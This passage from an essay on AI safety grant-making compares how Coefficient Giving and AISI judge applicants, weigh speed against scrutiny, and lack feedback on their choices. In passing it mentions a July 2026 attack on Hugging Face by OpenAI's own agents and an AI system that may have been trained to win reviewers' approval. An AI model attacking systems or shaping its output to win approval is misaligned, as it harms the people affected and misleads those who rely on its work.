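Grant-makers can also judge the applicants instead of the research. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to start an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The institute had no research to judge yet, but Tsimerman has won a Fields Medal and other mathematicians know his work well. The researcher has much less evidence of this kind about the AI system that wrote her proposal, especially if its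 developers trained it to win approval.

Another commenter questioned whether grant-making is as hard as the recruiting post implied. The Survival and Flourishing Fund temporarily hires people who investigate charities for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars. The commenter argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and if it doesn't, the fund should stop. The commenter didn't consider that quick judgements might be mediocre but still better than leaving the money unspent.

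The team leader replied that the new staff would spend much of their time working out what the field was missing, designing organisations to fill the gaps and finding people to run them, which takes far more time than responding to applications. If so, the field is at least partly short of people who can come up with good projects, as we would expect if judging projects is easier than generating them.

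Coefficient Giving has also sped up its judging. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grant-maker who investigated it. AISI was more cautious. It assessed more than 800 applications, asked for full proposals from 101, and had expert reviewers and a moderation board examine those before choosing 60. The slower process probably catches more mistakes, but it could also use up months that a good project needs.

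Neither funder gets reliable feedback on whether it chose well. In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, chief executive Alexander Berger says Coefficient Giving's early bets on AI "have aged really well". For example, OpenAI brought in Redwood and one other organisation to analyse the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents. That is good evidence that Redwood has useful expertise and that others respect it. But a funder can't infer from it whether Redwood's methods would work on a system much more capable than those agents.
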